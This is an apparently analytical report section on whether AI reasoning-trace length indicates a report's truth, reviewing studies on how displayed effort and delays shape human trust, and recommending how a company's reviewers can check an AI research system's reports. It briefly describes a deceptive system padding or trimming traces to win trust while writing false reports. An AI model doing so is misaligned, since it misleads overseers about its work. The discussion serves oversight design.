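The length of a reasoning trace might be an index, like the height of a tiger's scratch marks, though it isn't a costly signal here. The evidence above suggests that it is a loose index of difficulty and doubt. But a model can also produce a long trace by repeating itself, following a wordy style it learned in training, or counting, just as a small tiger could scratch higher by standing on a log.

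The link is therefore likely to weaken once anyone rewards length. Suppose half of a system's questions are easy for it and half are hard. It writes 4,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and 10,000 on each hard one and gets 60% right. A reader who knows this can tell from the length which answers need checking. Now suppose customers prefer answers that look thorough, and the developer trains the system on their ratings. If the system learns to write 10,000 tokens every time and the extra text adds nothing, 75% of its answers are still right overall, but customers are more impressed and can no longer use length to tell which answers to check.

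Something similar happened to the job applications on Freelancer.com, where a tailored proposal stopped predicting good work once AI could write one for anybody.

Rewarding short traces wouldn't solve the problem. If customers learned that long reasoning often goes with mistakes, a developer could train the system to write 4,000 tokens every time. Traces on hard questions would then be no longer than those on easy ones, and the system would lose computation it needed. If its accuracy on hard questions fell to 40%, only 65% of its reports would be right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME fell from 72% to 19% with reasoning off, which suggests the loss could be large.

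A deceptive system can produce a trace of whatever length its readers trust. It may need enough reasoning to get a hard question right, but it can write a false report after a trace of any length. The company can make length more informative by comparing each trace only with others from the same system, at the same settings and on similar tasks, and by leaving length out of its reward criteria. An unusually long trace would then be a reason to look more closely at the report.

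Even so, the evidence comes from questions with known answers, and research is different because a system may try many methods before it reports one. A long trace may therefore be a record of repeated attempts. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a system that tries 20 useless methods has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The report on that method would look the same as if the system had tried no others, and the effort that went into finding it would be a reason to trust it less. In this case, the company most needs to know the number of attempts, which it can get more reliably from its own experiment logs than from the trace.

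## How people respond to visible AI effort

The length of a reasoning trace is weak evidence that a report is true, but it may still influence the company's researchers. People often treat effort as a sign of quality, and psychologists were studying this habit long before chatbots displayed their reasoning.

### Judging work by the effort behind it

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) proposed that people use the effort behind a piece of work as a rule of thumb for how good it is. They ran three experiments, on a poem, paintings and medieval arms and armour, and varied only the information about effort. In the poem experiment, according to Big Think, half of the participants heard that the poem had taken four hours to write and the other half that it had taken longer. People rated the work more highly when they thought it had taken more time.

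Later studies suggest that the effect is real but unreliable. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* and found the effect again for paintings but not for the poem. A revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008) found in *Of great art and untalented artists* that what people infer from effort depends on whether they are thinking that good art takes effort or that it takes talent.

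Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, studied a related effect, in which people value a service more when they can see it working. They built a copy of a travel website and had 266 people search for the same flight. Some got their results immediately, and the rest waited 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

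Among those who waited, people who saw the search rated the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, but people who saw the search gave higher ratings at every wait length.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two such sites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait. When the slower site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

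Buell and Norton think people feel a service has worked hard for them and want to return the favour. Bradley suggested something similar about the receivers who trusted promises that took more work to send. If this is right, a reader might accept a long report partly out of consideration for whoever wrote it, without thinking it any more likely to be true.

### When people can read the reasoning

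*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people decide when to follow its advice. The 752 participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates from ratings of their education and experience. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

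One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group read a paragraph of reasoning before the recommendation, and a third read a longer version with three lines of argument.

Participants then judged another 20 candidates, this time also seeing a rating of each candidate's personality. This rating had the largest weight in the formula that determined the correct answers. The AI didn't have it, and the researchers told participants so.

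| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participants knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Seeing the reasoning made people follow the AI more often in both halves, although the effect of brief reasoning in the first half could be chance (p = .053). Chen, Gao and Liang designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the personality rating and less accurate than people who had it. Extra agreement therefore helped a little in the first half. In the second half, people had good reason to overrule the AI more often, but those who had seen its reasoning overruled it less often than the others.

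The groups that saw reasoning may have gained less accuracy partly because they did slightly better in the first half. They would have gained less even if all three groups had ended up equally accurate. The agreement figures are clearer evidence that the reasoning influenced people.

It is less clear that people were responding to effort. The extensive version was no more persuasive than the brief one, though readers who judged by effort should have found three arguments more persuasive than one. People may have found the arguments convincing, or found it harder to disagree with an AI that had given a reason.

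The researchers also had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning trace before showing it to participants. The rewrite was a short narrative that led to a clear decision, with no sign that the decision had been difficult. Many chatbots display similar summaries. A full trace, with its doubts and abandoned ideas, might persuade people less.

### When there is only a display or a pause

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot replied, two of the three groups saw a panel showing its "thinking" for five seconds. The panel contained a sentence or two about the chatbot's aims, emphasizing either empathy or expertise, but no argument for the advice that followed. The chatbot then made a short suggestion, using the same instructions in every group.

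People who saw the expertise message gave the chatbot an average of 71.6 on a 0 to 100 scale of "understanding and trust", compared with 61.7 for those who saw no thinking. Only one of the four questions behind this score is about trust. The others are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of its competence didn't differ reliably between the groups.

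Many participants took the thinking time as a sign of effort. One wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding" and that this gave them confidence. The display backfired for others because it led them to expect something better than the brief suggestion they got.

The group that saw no thinking also didn't have to wait five seconds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the pause. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested a pause alone. 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice-giving tasks. After each prompt, they saw only a pulsing cursor for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and then the answer appeared at the same speed for everyone. The server requested the answer immediately and held it back until the time was up, so the model did no extra work when the wait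 was longer.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 compared with 6.44). But the delay had no reliable effect on how much people said they trusted the answers or how many prompts they sent.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% believed the AI was thinking or processing, another 14% suspected a technical problem, and 45% said the delay made little or no difference to them.

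### The same answer, delivered in two ways

The most direct evidence comes from compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side and can vote for the better one. In March 2026, to save money, the site began reusing a model's earlier answers when another visitor typed the same opening prompt. A random draw decided whether the visitor got a stored answer or a fresh one.

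Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this draw as an experiment. Fresh answers appeared on the screen as the model wrote them, which took a median of 4.3 seconds. The site's code was supposed to release stored answers in small pieces so that they looked freshly written, but a flaw shortened the pauses, and the median stored answer appeared in 0.3 seconds.

When a visitor chose a winner between a stored answer and a fresh one, the stored answer won 22% of the time. The researchers also compared votes of this kind for 265 texts that had appeared both gradually and all at once. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once.

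Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, relative to the answer beside it. The model had written the text only once, usually about an hour earlier, for someone else, so both copies came from the same computation. The delivery affected visitors' judgement, though they may have thought they were judging only what the answers said.

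The contrast with an answer that was still being written probably caused part of the penalty, but it doesn't explain all of it, because stored answers also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers on the screen were stored. The study also doesn't show that visitors were rewarding effort. People may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually, and they may skim it when it appears all at once.

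### More time is not always better

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh. Some answers took longer because the company running the model was busy that day, which had nothing to do with the question. These slower answers did no better in the votes. Based on these estimates, doubling the time an answer took is unlikely to raise its chance of winning by more than 1.4 percentage points.

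This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that people thought slower answers were more thoughtful, perhaps because the two studies measured different delays. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, and the benefit came between 2 and 9 seconds. The compar:IA study measured the time until the last word, when visitors had often been watching the text appear for many seconds. A small rise in a thoughtfulness rating also may not change which of two answers someone prefers.

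Buell and Norton's first experiment fits the compar:IA results quite well. Showing the work made people value the service more, but making them wait longer didn't.

Longer waits on compar:IA also made visitors less likely to continue a conversation, an effect that the votes didn't capture. Visitors asked a second question in about 23% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Tan and colleagues found no such effect, but their participants were paid to finish three tasks, while visitors to a website can leave whenever they like.

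How people interpret a delay may also depend on how hard they think the task is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a study by Efendić and colleagues (2020) in which people judged algorithms' slow predictions to be less accurate. People think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't see a longer wait as a sign of better work. The company's researchers know their question is hard, so they might be more likely to see a long delay as a sign of careful work.

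The results on trust differ partly because the studies measured trust differently. Tan and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the information and found no reliable effect. Cox and colleagues found an effect on a scale that mostly measured whether people felt understood. Chen, Gao and Liang counted how often people followed the advice, the measure closest to what the company cares about. Someone may follow advice more often without saying, or even noticing, that they trust it more.

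### Whether people should have trusted the AI more

These experiments show that a display can make people rate an answer more highly or follow it more often. They don't show whether people trusted the AI too much or too little beforehand. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues measured whether the answers were good. Visitors to compar:IA called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared quickly. Speed doesn't affect whether a text is correct, but the result doesn't show which group of visitors judged it more accurately.

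In the hiring experiment, which had correct answers, the same display helped people when the AI was the better judge and hindered them when they judged better than the AI. Whether displaying reasoning makes people trust an AI too much therefore depends on how reliable the AI is and on what its readers already know.

A useful display would help readers accept more true claims and fewer false ones. Suppose the research system submits 100 reports, of which 60 are true. Without seeing the traces, readers accept 70% of the true reports and 40% of the false ones. They accept 58 reports in total, and 72% of those are true.

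Suppose readers see 100 reports, 60 of them true. If the traces impress them, they might accept 80% of the true reports and 60% of the false ones. They would accept 72 reports, 67% of them true. If the traces instead helped them spot mistakes, they might accept 80% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. They would accept 56 reports, 86% of them true. If researchers surveyed readers only about how much they trusted the system, the display that made their decisions worse might score higher.

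A display that impresses people can take very little effort to produce. A developer could hold back a finished answer for nine seconds, or release a stored one word by word, without doing any more work on it. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of some tools might deliberately delay answers, but warn that this could mislead users about how much reasoning has taken place. They recommend telling users when a delay is deliberate, or letting them control it.

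### What the company's researchers could do

The company's researchers differ from the people in these experiments, most of whom did short tasks with little at stake. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts might rely on an AI less because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or more if its reasoning uses their field's technical language. Nobody in these studies had to read 50,000 tokens. The company should therefore treat the influence of a long trace as a risk, even though no one has measured it in a case like this.

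Having each researcher form an opinion before seeing the system's reasoning may not stop the reasoning from influencing them. Participants in the hiring experiment did this for every candidate and were still influenced.

It would probably be safer if the person deciding whether to release the model never saw the trace. She could instead read the claim, the test scores recorded by the company's own software and the number of methods the system had tried. A colleague could read the trace and report specific problems to her, such as a test that the system had skipped, without saying how thorough the trace seemed. If the trace described an experiment that supported the claim, the colleague could find the result in the company's logs and give her that result.

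The company could also rule that a trace may count against a report but never in its favour. This would lose some information, since short traces are more often followed by correct answers, but a short trace alone wouldn't make the researchers confident enough to release the model.

Researchers should also write down anything relevant they know that the system doesn't, such as a plan to release the model in languages that the tests didn't cover. They could then require an answer to each point before accepting the report. Reminding them that the system lacks this information may not be enough, because participants in the hiring experiment knew what the AI was missing and still followed it more often after seeing its reasoning.

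None of these studies tested the precautions, but the company could test them on its own staff. It could collect old reports whose claims it has since checked, show the traces to a random half of its readers, and compare how many true and false reports each half accepts. But with 100 false reports in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points, and the reasoning in the hiring experiment changed agreement by less than five. Unless the company has thousands of checked reports, it will find it easier to keep the traces away from the people who make the decision than to measure the traces' influence on them.
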